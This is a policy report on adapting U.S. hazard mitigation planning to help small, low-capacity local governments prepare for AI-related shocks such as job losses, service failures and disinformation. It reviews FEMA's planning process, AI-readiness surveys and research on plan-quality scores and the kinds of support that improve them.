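# Preparing local governments with few resources for AI-driven disruptions

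## What hazard planning is and why it bears on AI shocks

Hazard mitigation planning is the work a government does before a disaster to reduce the long-term losses it would cause. In the United States, a town or county usually records this work in a hazard mitigation plan. The plan lists the local hazards, identifies the people, buildings and services they threaten, and describes the actions the government intends to take, such as raising a pump station above flood level. About 25,000 local governments have a current plan, which federal law requires for certain disaster funds.

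Local hazard plans deal with floods, tornadoes and ice storms. Small governments now also have to think about AI-related shocks, meaning sudden local harms that AI causes, speeds up or makes more likely. For example, an employer might shed jobs, a system behind a public service might fail, or false information might spread faster than officials can correct it. Planning for these shocks has no comparable history, so the closest evidence is twenty-five years of hazard plans, many of them from governments with few staff and nobody who could build a risk model. Only parts of that experience carry over well to AI.

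### How the Disaster Mitigation Act works

The U.S. Congress, in the *Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000*, gave a blunt reason for the law: spending on help after disasters kept rising, with no matching fall in the likelihood of future losses. Its remedy was to put a condition on money. The Act does not order a town to plan. A town that wants certain federal funds has to write a plan first, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has to approve it. The cycle runs like this:

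1. The local government drafts the plan. The Act itself asks for little: a process for identifying the area's natural hazards, risks and vulnerabilities, a description of actions to reduce them, and a strategy for carrying those actions out. FEMA spells out the required parts in a policy guide, whose current version took effect in April 2025.
2. Residents and neighboring governments comment on the draft. FEMA's *Review of the Plan*, part of its handbook for local planners, puts this step before any official review.
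3. The state reviews the plan, works with the local government on revisions, and sends it to FEMA's regional office. FEMA has handed some states the power to approve local plans themselves.
4. FEMA reviews it, within 45 days if possible. A plan that meets the rules gets the status "approvable pending adoption".
5. The local governing body formally adopts the plan, and approval follows. FEMA's *Adopting Your Local Mitigation Plan* (2024) gives it one year to do so. After that the government must show that its risk assessment and strategy are still current. A council may also adopt the plan before the review, with wording that leaves room for corrections.
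6. Within five years the government updates the plan and submits it again. If it doesn't, it loses its eligibility.

An approved plan makes a town eligible for federal mitigation grants, which fund work that reduces future damage. According to *Municipal Participation*, Lancaster County's guidance for its Pennsylvania towns, FEMA requires a local plan for these grants but not for public assistance or aid to individuals after a disaster.

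Congress expected some places to struggle with this. States must support local plans and provide technical assistance, meaning expert time, data or training instead of money. A government may spend up to 7% of its federal mitigation grants on writing and updating its plan. As first written, the Act let the federal government pay up to 75% of the cost of a project undertaken before a disaster, and up to 90% in a poor community of 3,000 people or fewer.

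According to FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Status*, more than 25,200 local governments had approved or approvable plans in about 2024. Nearly 84.5% of the population lives in a place with a current plan. Some gaps persist, though. *Addressing Hazard Mitigation Planning Needs in Low-Capacity Jurisdictions* (Riley, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) compared FEMA's maps of Oklahoma, Arkansas, Texas and Louisiana from March 2022 and January 2025. Many jurisdictions had an expired plan or none on both maps.

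### Low-capacity governments

A low-capacity government is a local government short of staff, technical skill, grant experience, money or political support for planning. Being short of any one of these is enough under this definition, which follows the one Riley and colleagues used. Their study ran four rounds of focus groups between May 2023 and February 2025 with 31 planners, emergency managers and other officials, whose work covered about 160 jurisdictions in the four states. The participants classed their own communities as low-capacity. When asked why, they most often named staffing, which eleven of them mentioned. Eight of those had no staff for the work, and three had staff without the right knowledge. Five participants named funding, three a small population and two a lack of support from residents. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the 31 participants don't represent the whole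 country, or even the four states.

*Mapping Rural Local Government Capacity for Climate Resilience Projects* (Smith, Goto and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Public Administration Review*, reports that over 85% of U.S. municipalities have fewer than 10,000 people. Riley and colleagues cite it for their figure of 85%. *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026), a Route Fifty commentary by a business dean at a Maryland college, counts roughly 19,500 municipalities, more than 10,000 of them with under 1,000 residents. The 85% share and the total of 19,500 imply that more than 16,500 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 people.

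That figure counts small places, and size is only a rough proxy for capacity. A town of 6,000 with a good planner has more capacity than a county of 40,000 with none. The figure also leaves out counties. *A Rural Capacity Map*, from the research group Headwaters Economics, is more useful for judging a particular place because its index combines twelve indirect measures of capacity, including local government staffing. The group built it partly because outside money tends to go to places with larger staffs and more expertise, while the communities most in need may never apply.

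A hypothetical county has 9,000 residents and 3,800 local jobs, 300 of them in one customer-service center. It has a town water system, a general fund of $12 million and a half-time emergency manager.

### Three kinds of AI-related shock

The evidence for the three shocks differs a good deal in strength.

Rice (2026), in *Local Economies in Motion*, a September article for the National League of Cities, summarizes research showing that employment has fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, including customer service representatives. The article also reports that AI's effect on overall employment is modest, and that firms that adopted AI across the business grew their headcount by 10% over the following two years. Both findings can be true, but the national average is less useful to a small county than the decline in particular occupations. The invented county has about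 8% of its jobs in a single building, all in one of the occupations where early-career employment has fallen.

The clearest current example of a service failure is ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a government's files and demand payment. *Key Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues Facing U.S. Counties* (2026), from the National Association of Counties (NACo), describes counties as frequent targets. It also says that AI tools give attackers more ways in and that attacks on county chatbots are increasing. These claims are the judgment of former county technology chiefs, and the publication gives no count of incidents. Ransomware existed before today's AI tools, so AI makes a familiar failure more likely.

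The evidence on false information mostly measures how worried people are about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024) reports a survey by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), the professional body for local government managers. Seventy percent of respondents picked AI-generated disinformation that improperly influences public policy as one of their most urgent concerns, more than picked any other option. The survey did not ask about forged evacuation orders during a flood, which are a different problem.

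### How few governments have AI staff or policies

Rice's article also reports that 96% of mayors are interested in using AI, 10% have assigned staff to it, 9% of local governments have a formal AI policy, and 38% of technology leaders say their organizations are not prepared to use AI safely and effectively. These figures come from three older surveys of different people, so they may not reflect conditions in September 2026.

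The 10% and the 9% are from the ICMA survey, which ran in April and May 2024 and drew 635 responses, mostly from chief administrative officers and their deputies. The 10% is therefore a share of local governments, not of mayors. In the same survey, 69% of respondents had taken none of the listed steps on AI, such as a policy, staff training, a committee or a budget line. The 38% is from a Public Technology Institute survey of more than 200 local government IT executives in July and August 2024. American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024) reports that the 38% chose the answer "not prepared at all", which is stronger than Rice's paraphrase. Only 11% had a single person in charge of coordinating AI.

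The 96% figure has changed the most from its original meaning. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low*, which describes a worldwide survey, reports that 96% of city staff expressed interest in generative AI. Among the 80 mayors who took part, 78% were interested or extremely interested.

More recent evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. For *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 officials, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks, and most had no policy on it. Silva and colleagues note that the sample is small and self-selected. In Ohio, a third of local health departments had no one clearly responsible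 for decisions about AI, and NACCHO, the national association of local health officials, found that gaps in governance, policy and training were wider in smaller jurisdictions.

The true figures for the smallest towns are probably worse than any of these. According to Route Fifty's commentary, professional associations survey their members, but most small towns aren't members and many have no manager to receive the questionnaire. Surveys of IT executives also miss towns that don't have one. Only about a tenth of respondents to ICMA's survey came from communities of fewer than 2,500 people.

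These four figures also measure only whether a government is ready to use AI, not whether it is ready for the disruption AI may cause. A county could have an excellent policy on staff use of chatbots and no idea what to do in the month its largest private employer closes. A low score is at best a hint that a government is also unprepared for disruption.

### What carries over from hazard planning

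The strongest reason to borrow from hazard planning is that the same person would plan for both hazards and AI shocks. Route Fifty's commentary describes a clerk-treasurer in an Indiana town of 1,200 who runs payroll, utility billing and building permits, takes the council minutes, and is the town's technology officer by default. Whatever she learned from helping with a hazard plan about how much planning work one person can handle applies directly to a plan for AI shocks.

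The commissioners also face a similar decision in both cases. Nobody in the invented county can say whether a tornado will hit within five years or whether the customer-service center will close. Either way, the commissioners would spend staff time now to prepare for a loss that may never come, or may come after they have left office. One of the largest frustrations for the officials whom Riley and colleagues interviewed was having to explain the value of mitigation to local leaders repeatedly, and one official remarked that "even $100-200K is a lot of money for rural counties".

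Small governments also depend on higher levels of government for data, money and approval, and hazard planning shows how that can go wrong. One participant used the same template for several jurisdictions, and different reviewers sent the plans back for different reasons. AI guidance already has a similar problem. State resources are often written as if every local government had a city manager who reads policy briefs and an IT director who can put them into practice.

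One of Congress's stated aims in 2000 was to keep critical services and facilities working after a disaster. That aim fits AI shocks almost word for word, because the cause of a disruption hardly matters. Residents need water whether a flood or a software fault has stopped the pumps, and much of the town's response (manual operation, spare parts, a neighboring town's tanker) is the same.

### Where the comparison breaks

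A planner preparing for floods can usually find a map and a history of past damage. The 2000 Act also provided for maps, in at least five states, that would show several natural hazards together. No such map exists for AI, and loss records will be hard to build because people disagree about what caused the losses, which they rarely do after a flood. Rice reports that economists doubt many of the companies that blame AI for layoffs, and instead attribute the cuts to over-hiring after the pandemic. If the invented county's center cut 100 jobs, the emergency manager might never learn whether AI was the cause. This is a serious gap for a method that begins with past losses, and it gives a small government reason to rank risks by what would stop working and for how long.

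AI also changes faster than hazard plans are updated. A county whose plan was approved in the summer of 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, does not have to update it under federal rules until the summer of 2027. Five years is short enough to keep up with most changes in flood risk as towns grow and the climate warms, but it is too long for AI, so at least part of the plan needs much more frequent updates.

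Counties often have less control over their exposure to AI than over their exposure to floods. A county can decide where houses go and buy out the lots that flood, but an employer's head office or a software vendor often makes the decisions that expose it to AI. NACo notes that counties have to sign multi-year technology contracts while the tools are still changing. In *The Promise and Peril Arrive on the Front Lines*, Chase (2026), writing as head of the same association, lists power demand, water use, land disputes and workforce changes, and concludes that "all of it lands on us first". Loudoun County, Virginia, which Chase describes, collects more than $1.2 billion a year in tax revenue from its data centers, for the county and its schools. A county of 9,000 people with no data center may get the workforce changes without the revenue.

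The last difference is money, and it may matter most. The Act's planning requirement covers natural hazards, and approval of a plan opens no grant for AI shocks. Even for natural hazards, funding has been unreliable lately. The Congressional Research Service, in *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026), found no new mitigation funding approved since March 2025 apart from congressional earmarks, though FEMA (2026) was taking applications for flood mitigation again by May. Riley and colleagues' participants felt that a hazard plan returned too little for the time it took, even with the prospect of a grant. An AI plan therefore has to be short enough for a half-time employee to finish and useful enough that the county would want it without a grant.

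## How plans are scored and where small governments fell short

FEMA reviews hazard plans on a pass-or-fail basis. On the form that FEMA (2025) used for the plan of Littleton, Massachusetts, the reviewer marks each requirement "met" or "not met". FEMA received the plan on February 11, declined to approve it on April 22, received it again on May 20, and found it approvable pending adoption sixteen days later. Littleton officials could learn from this review which requirements they had missed, but not whether the rest of the plan was more than adequate.

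Researchers score plans for quality, meaning how fully a plan contains the features they expect of a good one. This is a finer measure than FEMA's review, which a plan can pass with a low quality score. Frazier and colleagues (2013) examined county plans in Washington State and observed that counties generally write to FEMA's base-level criteria, and that national criteria can lead to overly broad plans. Researchers score each part of a plan separately, so their results also show which parts small governments tend to write well and which they tend to cover in too little detail.

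### What the scorers look for

Trained coders read a plan and mark which items on a checklist it contains, with the items grouped under several principles. *Mitigating flood risk and enhancing community resilience to natural disasters* (Kim and Marcouiller, 2017) describes the scheme of the mid-1990s, which had three principles: the fact base, the goals and the policies. Later researchers added coordination, participation and implementation.

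*Assessing the Relationship Between Hazard Mitigation Plan Quality and Rural Status* (Horney, Naimi, Lyles and colleagues, 2012) assessed hazard mitigation plans from southeastern counties with a checklist of 554 items under six principles.

| Principle | What coders look for | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | The future conditions the community wants, such as public safety | 14 |
| Fact base | The hazards, the people and property at risk, and what the government can already do | 60 |
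| Policies | Actions toward the goals, such as buying out flood-prone houses, regulation or public education | 108 |
| Implementation and monitoring | Who carries out each action, by when and at what cost, and how the government will track progress | 175 |
| Coordination | Which other governments, agencies and nonprofit groups have a part | 184 |
| Participation | How residents joined the planning, for example through an advisory committee | 13 |

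Other researchers divide the list differently, for instance by scoring a vision statement separately from the goals, which makes seven components.

The table covers only the written document, so a coder will credit a plan for naming the person responsible for an action even if that person retired the year before.

### The scoring formula

Feinberg (2019), in *What factors influence the quality of hazard mitigation plans in Washington State?*, a dissertation covering 34 county plans, sets out the usual formula. An item scores 0 if the plan does not mention it, 1 if the plan mentions it briefly and 2 if the plan describes it in detail. Then, for each component:

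component score = 10 × (sum of the item scores) ÷ (2 × number of items)

Each item can earn up to two points. A component's score is the points the plan earned divided by the points possible, then multiplied by 10, so every component is scored from 0 to 10, however many items it has. The total is the sum of the component scores. Feinberg's checklist has 126 items in seven components, so a perfect plan would score 70.

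Suppose the invented county has drafted a short plan for AI-related shocks, and a planner from the next county agrees to score it. The checklist here is much shorter than real ones.

The fact base has six items, each worth up to 2 points. The draft gets 2 points for its list of large employers, which includes the 300 jobs at the customer-service center. It also gets 2 points each for its inventory of the software behind the water system and payroll and its description of where residents get emergency news. It gets 1 point each for past outages, staff skills and contract end dates, which it covers in one sentence each. The total is 9 out of 12, or 7.5 on a 10-point scale.

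The policies component has ten items. The draft has one sentence each on running the pumps by hand, calling the state workforce agency if the center closes, and posting notices at the firehouse. It omits the other seven items, including a reserve for lost revenue and a rule for confirming unusual payment requests. The draft therefore earns 3 of 20 points, which scales to 1.5 out of 10.

The two components add up to 9 out of 20. A plan that scored 4.5 on each would have the same total, but it would contain less about the county and more about what to do. A manager should therefore read the component scores before the total. In the example, they suggest that the county knows what it could lose but has written down almost nothing it would do about it.

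For some items, Feinberg's checklist gave little guidance on where a 1, for brief coverage, ended and a 2 began. He generally gave a 1 to anything covered in a paragraph or less, and he scored all the plans alone. He suggested that future studies could avoid the unclear boundary by scoring items only as present or absent. The southeastern studies do this. Each component's score is 10 times the share of its items that are present, so the maximum for six components is 60. Coders agree more easily on whether a topic appears, but with this method a plan earns as much for one sentence as for three useful pages.

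### Rural and urban plans in three southeastern states

Horney and colleagues expected rural plans to score lower because rural governments have fewer resources. They compared plans that 36 rural and 21 urban counties in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina adopted between 2004 and 2009. The rural counties were outside metropolitan areas and had urban populations under 20,000. The invented county would also fit this definition unless it was in a metropolitan area. Rural status is an imperfect proxy for low capacity.

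To compare the groups, they modeled the logarithm of the expected number of items in a plan as a baseline plus an amount β if the county was urban, so *e*^β is the ratio of urban to rural items. For policies, β was 0.21 and *e*^0.21 is 1.23, so urban plans had 23% more policy items. They then adjusted the ratios for county population and differences between states. A ratio above 1 means urban plans had more items. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

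| Principle | Average items, rural | Average items, urban | Adjusted urban-to-rural ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | 5.9 | 7.0 | 1.07 (0.88 to 1.30) |
| Fact base | 30.6 | 33.3 | 1.25 (1.03 to 1.50) |
| Policies | 17.9 | 22.0 | 1.23 (1.00 to 1.53) |
| Implementation and monitoring | 30.9 | 29.9 | 0.83 (0.51 to 1.36) |
| Coordination | 19.8 | 14.5 | 0.70 (0.56 to 0.87) |
| Participation | 4.9 | 5.3 | 1.14 (0.95 to 1.36) |

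The columns add up to about 110 of 554 items for the average rural plan and 112 for the average urban one. Rural plans had fewer items on facts and policies but more on coordination.

Rural plans had about 37% more coordination items than urban plans (19.8 versus 14.5). Horney and colleagues write that rural plans had 27% more, but 27% is how many fewer items urban plans had than rural ones.

Horney and colleagues attribute the urban lead in facts and policies to staff, certified planners and mapping software. For coordination, they point to rural offices' small staffs, who have known each other for years and often hold jobs in more than one agency. These ties could be a real strength, and a plan for AI shocks could use them, because a failure of the town's software would involve the water operator, the clerk and the sheriff at once. The coordination result could also partly reflect how participants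 are counted, since one person who holds three posts may appear as three agencies on the list.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on any single ratio. The urban plans came from two earlier projects in which two coders read every plan, but only one in six rural plans was read by two coders. Coders agreed 88% of the time for the urban group and 90% for the rural group. However, the average plan contained about a fifth of the items, and two coders who each ticked a fifth of the boxes at random would still agree 68% of the time. The adjustment for population is also delicate, because urban and rural counties seldom have the same number of people. It moved the fact base ratio from 1.09, with an interval that included 1, to 1.25, with an interval that did not. Horney and colleagues advise caution about such shifts in a sample this small.

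### Eighty-four rural counties and six coastal states

In a larger study of rural counties alone, *Assessing the Quality of Rural Hazard Mitigation Plans*, Salvesen, Horney and Nguyen (2016) drew twelve counties at random from each of eight southeastern states, which had 379 rural counties in total. They obtained 84 of the 96 plans. Ten of the missing twelve were from Tennessee, where counties worried about releasing confidential risk data. Consultants had prepared 68 of the 84 plans.

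The scores were low. The table below compares them with the earlier averages, converted to the same scale by dividing by the number of items and multiplying by 10. The 36 rural counties are probably nearly all among the 84, since twelve counties from each of three states makes 36. The two rural columns are therefore not independent evidence.

| Principle | 84 rural counties | 36 rural counties | 21 urban counties |
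| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact base | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Goals | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Participation | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Implementation and monitoring | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Policies | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Coordination | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The 84 plans average about 18 points out of 60. This average isn't comparable to a school grade, because no sensible plan would contain all 184 coordination items.

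Salvesen and colleagues were puzzled that coordination was the weakest principle in their study, since it had been a rural strength in the earlier comparison. After conversion to a common scale, the rural coordination score is 1.1 in both studies. Rural plans did better than urban plans on coordination in the earlier comparison, but neither group did much of it, at least by this checklist.

The number of checklist items also affects these rankings. Each component is worth 10 points, so one of the 13 participation items adds 0.77 points, while one of the 184 coordination items adds 0.05. Salvesen and colleagues noticed that principles with more items generally scored lower. The comparison between fact base and policies is less affected because their item counts are closer (60 and 108) and the gap between their scores is wide (5.1 and 1.5).

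They found the same gap when they read individual plans. A typical weak plan mapped the hazards and estimated the number of vulnerable buildings, but its policies were narrow and made little use of this information. They covered emergency management and the protection of structures, but not relocating buildings out of hazard areas. The invented county's draft deliberately follows this pattern, and its policy score of 1.5 is the rural average.

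Lyles, Berke and Smith (2014) compared 175 plans from coastal places in California, Florida, Georgia, North Carolina, Texas and Washington, the same six states studied in *The Role of Hazard Mitigation Planning in Building Local Capacity and Commitment* (Smith, Lyles and Berke 2013). Feinberg describes the plans' quality as low to moderate, with relatively high scores for goals and relatively low scores for policies and coordination. On equivalent measures, the coastal plans scored higher than the 84 rural plans on five of the six principles, most by a considerable margin. The rural plans scored higher on the fact base.

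The two comparisons give conflicting results on the fact base and coordination. On the fact base, urban counties scored higher in three southeastern states, but rural counties scored higher than the coastal sample. In both comparisons, rural plans scored lower on goals, policies and participation, though only the policies gap was large in the southeastern ratios after adjustment. The groups differ in more than capacity. PreventionWeb's *Study examines hazard mitigation, recovery plans for coastal cities* describes the 175 plans as coming from both counties and municipalities, and coastal places have their own reasons to take hazards seriously.

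It is unclear how widely these results apply. Feinberg found no urban-rural gap in Washington State. Researchers know little about inland plans, according to the Southern Climate Impacts Planning Program's *Headwinds in the Heartland?*. Its own inland study covered six counties, with a principal city in each and populations from 50,000 to 500,000, far larger than the places this report is about. The southeastern plans are also old, although the University of Kansas's *Study shows little improvement in mandated disaster plans despite required updates* (2023) reports that plans from a different set of 84 jurisdictions mostly did not improve when updated.

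### The reasons planners gave

Scores show where a plan is weak but not why. The best source on the reasons is the work of Riley and colleagues, whose focus groups in four states named staffing most often. Having staff was not always enough. One planner said, "I have staff, but not necessarily people who have the needed knowledge". Only 17 of the 31 participants remained by the fourth round, partly because of job changes. When a county's plan was written by one person, the county can lose most of its knowledge of the plan if that person changes jobs.

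When Riley and colleagues asked about FEMA's regional planning template, participants most often had trouble with the section on mitigation strategy, where a county lists what it will do. The rural plans also scored badly there. Participants said they had little information about which actions were possible, and they wanted a database of actions with price ranges and examples of funding, including actions a poor county could afford. A planner whose plan scores 1.5 on policies may therefore understand the county's problems perfectly well but have no list of affordable remedies to choose from. A half-time emergency manager writing about AI shocks would be in the same position, probably with fewer examples to copy.

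The template had reached few of its potential users. Of the 19 participants who answered a survey question about it, 16 had not used it or were not sure whether they or their jurisdiction had. The sample is tiny, and "not sure" may partly reflect staff turnover, but the template dated from 2015 and the respondents write such plans for a living. One participant thought it was adequate for larger jurisdictions but that smaller ones needed a more detailed version. Participants also wanted shorter plans with fewer requirements. A template for AI-driven disruptions in small towns could aim for both more guidance and less paperwork.

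Reviews gave planners little useful feedback. One planner said "It's more of a pass/fail plan review" and that the state and FEMA offered few suggestions for improvement. This kind of review gives planners little reason to strengthen their policies beyond what approval requires. Participants wanted reviewers to focus less on trivial details and more on what a jurisdiction intended to do.

The difficulty of getting grants also discouraged ambitious plans. Participants said that their projects could not meet grant thresholds and that applying felt futile when larger jurisdictions were competing for the same funds. They also said that some rural counties have few or no other plans, which makes it hard to follow the common advice to build mitigation into existing ones.

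Plan scores and local experience differ most clearly on public involvement. Participation scored 4.2 among the 84 rural counties, one of the better results. But a participant in the four-state groups described a "hard time trying to get the public involved" and difficulty getting even representatives of each jurisdiction to attend. The officials Salvesen and colleagues interviewed also described public involvement as slight. The checklist gives points for techniques such as a public notice or an advisory committee, so a plan can earn a point for announcing a meeting that nobody attended.

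Those 21 interviews in seven highly vulnerable counties also revealed a problem after plans were adopted. Most of the officials knew that their county had a plan, but few could describe what was in it. People outside emergency management were often unsure of their part in carrying it out, and some stayed away to avoid "stepping on the toes" of the emergency managers. *Accounting for vulnerable populations in rural hazard mitigation plans*, a related survey of the lead officials in 96 rural southeastern counties, found that emergency management was responsible for carrying out the plan in most counties. A fire chief or finance clerk in such a county may reasonably conclude that the plan is somebody else's job. That would be a serious mistake in an AI-driven disruption, because the finance clerk may be the first to notice that the payroll system has failed.

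### Whether a higher score means less damage

Plan quality matters more if places with better plans lose less. The evidence usually offered for this comes from the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. California law requires every local government to include a seismic safety element in its land use plan. Nelson and French (2002), in *Plan quality and mitigating damage from natural disasters*, scored these elements and compared the scores with the damage. Fewer homes were damaged where the local government had a high-quality fact base, goals for seismic safety, regulations for building in hazardous areas, and policies to raise public awareness of the risk.

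Because every government had to write an element, the comparison avoided bias from differences between places that chose to plan and places that did not. A careful town could still have written a better element and also inspected its buildings more strictly, in which case the study would attribute some of the effect of inspections to the plan. Other research on the same earthquake found that location and ground conditions were the most important predictors of damage, that planning had a small but measurable effect, and that enforcement of building codes also mattered.

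Nelson and French also studied one earthquake in one region, and parts of land use plans, which shape where and how people may build. A hazard mitigation plan does not do this by itself. A county can adopt one and become eligible for grants while leaving its zoning unchanged.

The results for floods conflict. In *Mitigating Flood Loss through Local Comprehensive Planning in Florida*, Kang (2009) scored the flood policies in 53 local comprehensive plans, which earned an average of 36% of the possible points. Better policies had little discernible effect on insured flood damage after Kang controlled for physical conditions, development, and social and economic factors. Kang suggests several explanations, including policies that governments never carried out and the characteristics of flood insurance. Altered wetlands and a coastal location were associated with considerably higher losses, and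 very strong leadership was associated with lower losses.

Kim and Marcouiller reached the opposite conclusion about hazard mitigation plans in 160 counties of the Mississippi River basin, reporting that counties with better plans had smaller flood losses. These plans are the closest match to those small governments write today, and the result would be the most useful one if it were solid, but two problems weaken it considerably.

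The counties adopted their plans between 2005 and 2014, but the flood losses are from 2000 to 2009, so many of the floods came before the plan that was supposed to reduce them. Kim and Marcouiller acknowledge that a flood may prompt a better plan, and that their analysis does not establish which came first.

The other problem is that some of the paper's significance markings don't match its numbers. The coefficient for total plan quality is −1.15, with a standard error of 2.71, and the paper marks it as statistically significant at the 10% level. An estimate normally has to be at least 1.6 times its standard error to be significant at that level, and this one is less than half of its standard error. The coefficients for fact base and goals are also marked as significant but are too small relative to their standard errors. In the simplest model, only the coordination coefficient meets the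 threshold, at −2.61 with a standard error of 1.00, and it no longer does in the models that separate counties by the size of their losses. The coordination score was also based on only four items, one of which appeared in every plan.

A county that wants to lower its losses should therefore use the score to find gaps in its plan, since there is only weak evidence that the score predicts losses. There is some evidence that money helps. Counties that received federal mitigation grants after disasters between 2010 and 2015 were likely to have less property damage from later hazards. An approved hazard plan makes a county eligible for those grants even if the plan scores poorly, while a plan for AI shocks has to reduce losses through its own contents.

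The Northridge finding is the hardest to apply to AI disruptions. The regulations there governed building in hazardous areas, which local governments control, but the hypothetical county can't pass an ordinance that keeps the customer-service center open. It does control its software contracts, the water plant's operating procedures and how it sends emergency notices. If a better plan reduces the county's losses at all, it will probably do so through policies in these areas, and the 84 rural counties had their second-lowest score on policies.

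## Which kinds of support raised plan quality

A small government may get help with its hazard plan from state guidance or training, a grant that pays for staff time, a consultant who writes the plan, or a neighboring county that shares its own plan as an example. Some governments also work under a state law that sets out what their plans must contain. The researchers who compared these kinds of support studied existing plans, and none of them assigned help to counties at random. A well-run county may both seek help and write a good plan, which can make the help look more effective than it was.

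### Feinberg's model of Washington State plans

The most detailed comparison comes from Washington State, where Feinberg scored 34 county plans on his 70-point scale. They averaged 44.8 points, and 24 fell within 5 points of that average. San Juan County had the lowest score (35.0) and King County, which contains Seattle, had the highest (54.4). The plans covered 36 of the state's 39 counties. The other three, Adams, Ferry and Klickitat, are rural and had no plan because they lacked resources. The Washington results below therefore exclude the counties that probably needed help most.

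Feinberg then looked for what the better plans had in common. He sent a survey to 746 email addresses of people named in the plans, who could pass it on to colleagues, and 168 people who had worked on a plan responded. He also collected figures on each county's grants and disaster losses, and sorted the counties into seven groups of similar places, which he called peers. Nobody from Wahkiakum County answered the survey, so the model covers 33 plans. It has this form:

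plan score = baseline + peer group effect + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₉*x*₉ + error

Each *x* is a factor describing the county or its plan. Each *b* is the number of points associated with one more unit of *x* when the other factors stay the same. The peer group effect was almost zero, so in practice this is an ordinary regression. Feinberg ran it with all nine factors, then again with only the three that had predicted plan quality.

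| Factor | One unit is | Nine factors: points (standard error) | Three factors: points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan cites the state's hazard plan | Yes instead of no | 7.31 (3.34) | 5.99 (2.18) |
| Federal planning grants, 2006–2015 | $10,000 | 0.095 (0.042) | 0.088 (0.039) |
| Peer counties' disaster losses, 1960–2017 | $10 million | 0.0059 (0.0030) | 0.0052 (0.0024) |
| Ability of the planning group to act together | One step on a 5-point scale | 1.77 (1.46) | |
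| Quality of the group's discussions | One step on a 5-point scale | −1.41 (2.40) | |
| Versions of the plan so far | One version | 1.69 (1.39) | |
| Plan cites FEMA's review checklist | Yes instead of no | −4.98 (4.57) | |
| County's own disaster losses, 1960–2017 | $10 million | −0.011 (0.007) | |
| Physical risk from natural hazards | One step on a 5-point scale | −0.05 (0.82) | |

A coefficient about twice as large as its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and only the top three rows meet or nearly meet that threshold. The nine factors together account for 52% of the variation in scores, and the top three account for 39%.

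Thirty-three counties is a small sample for nine factors, so one unusual county can change a coefficient a lot. Refitting the three-factor model to the county data in Feinberg's appendix reproduces his coefficients exactly, but leaving out one or two counties changes them considerably. Leaving out the counties that most favor a result always weakens it, so the checks below don't prove that any effect is absent. They show how few counties each effect depends on.

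### Guidance from the state

Plans that cited the state's hazard plan scored 6 to 7 points higher, the largest effect in the model. On Feinberg's checklist, 6 points is roughly equivalent to covering eleven more items in detail instead of leaving them out.

Such an effect has a plausible explanation. According to FEMA's *The State's Role in Hazard Mitigation Planning*, a state plan gives local governments information and guidance on the state's risks, capabilities and priorities, which can help them develop their own plans. The survey fits this explanation, since 31 of the 34 respondents who had helped to write a plan had looked for information from state government, more than from any other source.

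The estimate is large but fragile because it depends heavily on two counties. Twenty-nine of the 33 plans cited the state plan, so the comparison is between those 29 and the plans of Benton, Clallam, Pierce and San Juan counties. Benton (42.4) and Clallam (44.7) scored fairly close to the 45.6 average of the 29. Pierce (36.8) and San Juan (35.0) had the two lowest scores in the state, and San Juan's plan was an original version that FEMA had not yet approved. Without Pierce and San Juan, the coefficient falls from 6.0 points to 0.4, with a standard error of 2.7.

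County staff wrote all four of these plans, and staff-written plans generally scored lower. Among staff-written plans, the gap between those that cited the state plan and those that didn't is 4.3 points. Careful authors who read widely may also be more likely to cite the state plan. In addition, the checklist gives credit for coordination with other levels of government, which a citation could help to earn.

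Feinberg concluded that the state's role in county planning is important and that state and federal officials should find the result encouraging. The mechanism is believable, and the survey shows that plan writers turn to the state. But the 6 points are a poor guide to how much a state document would improve a county's plan.

### Planning grants

An extra $100,000 in grants was associated with a plan quality score 0.9 to 1.0 points higher out of 70, or about two more checklist items covered in detail. The results table doesn't give the unit for the grant coefficient, so this estimate uses the unit in Feinberg's appendix, which lists grants in tens of thousands of dollars. King County's entry there, 77.20, matches the $771,989.80 he reports in the text.

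That is a small return. The median county received about $82,000 over the ten years, and by the model's estimate it would score less than one point higher than a county that received nothing. If the invented county spent $50,000 on planning, about 0.4% of its general fund, its predicted gain would be half a point.

Even this estimate depends on King County, which received the most money and wrote the best plan. Without King, the coefficient falls to 0.061 (standard error 0.048), which is compatible with no effect. Pierce County received more than $515,000 and had the second-lowest score. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A county with enough staff to win grants might have written a good plan without them, and some of the money may have arrived after the county finished its plan, since Feinberg counted grants up to 2015.

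The model includes only counties that had a plan, so it can't measure the effect of grants that let a county write its first one, which is probably the most important use of a grant for a low-capacity government. Klickitat, one of the three counties without a plan, later received a FEMA grant and began writing one.

### Examples and warnings from other counties

Counties whose peers had suffered larger disaster losses tended to write better plans. Each additional $1 billion in peers' losses was associated with a plan score 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. Feinberg interprets this to mean that counties learn from their neighbors' disasters. A county's own past losses had no such relationship with its score.

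Clark County accounts for much of the pattern. It had the second-best plan, and its peers, Cowlitz and Skamania, had lost $13.4 billion between them. Mount St. Helens is in Skamania County, so the 1980 eruption probably explains a good part of that total. Without Clark, the coefficient drops from 0.0052 to 0.0032, and its standard error is just as large.

The survey also casts doubt on the peer groups. Respondents named 17 cases in which their county had consulted another county's plan, and only 5 involved counties in the same peer group. Rural Lewis County, for example, had used the plans of urban Clark and Pierce counties. In all 17 cases, though, both counties were on the same side of the Cascade Mountains and so faced similar hazards. Planners seem to look for counties that face similar hazards, whether or not those counties resemble their own in other ways.

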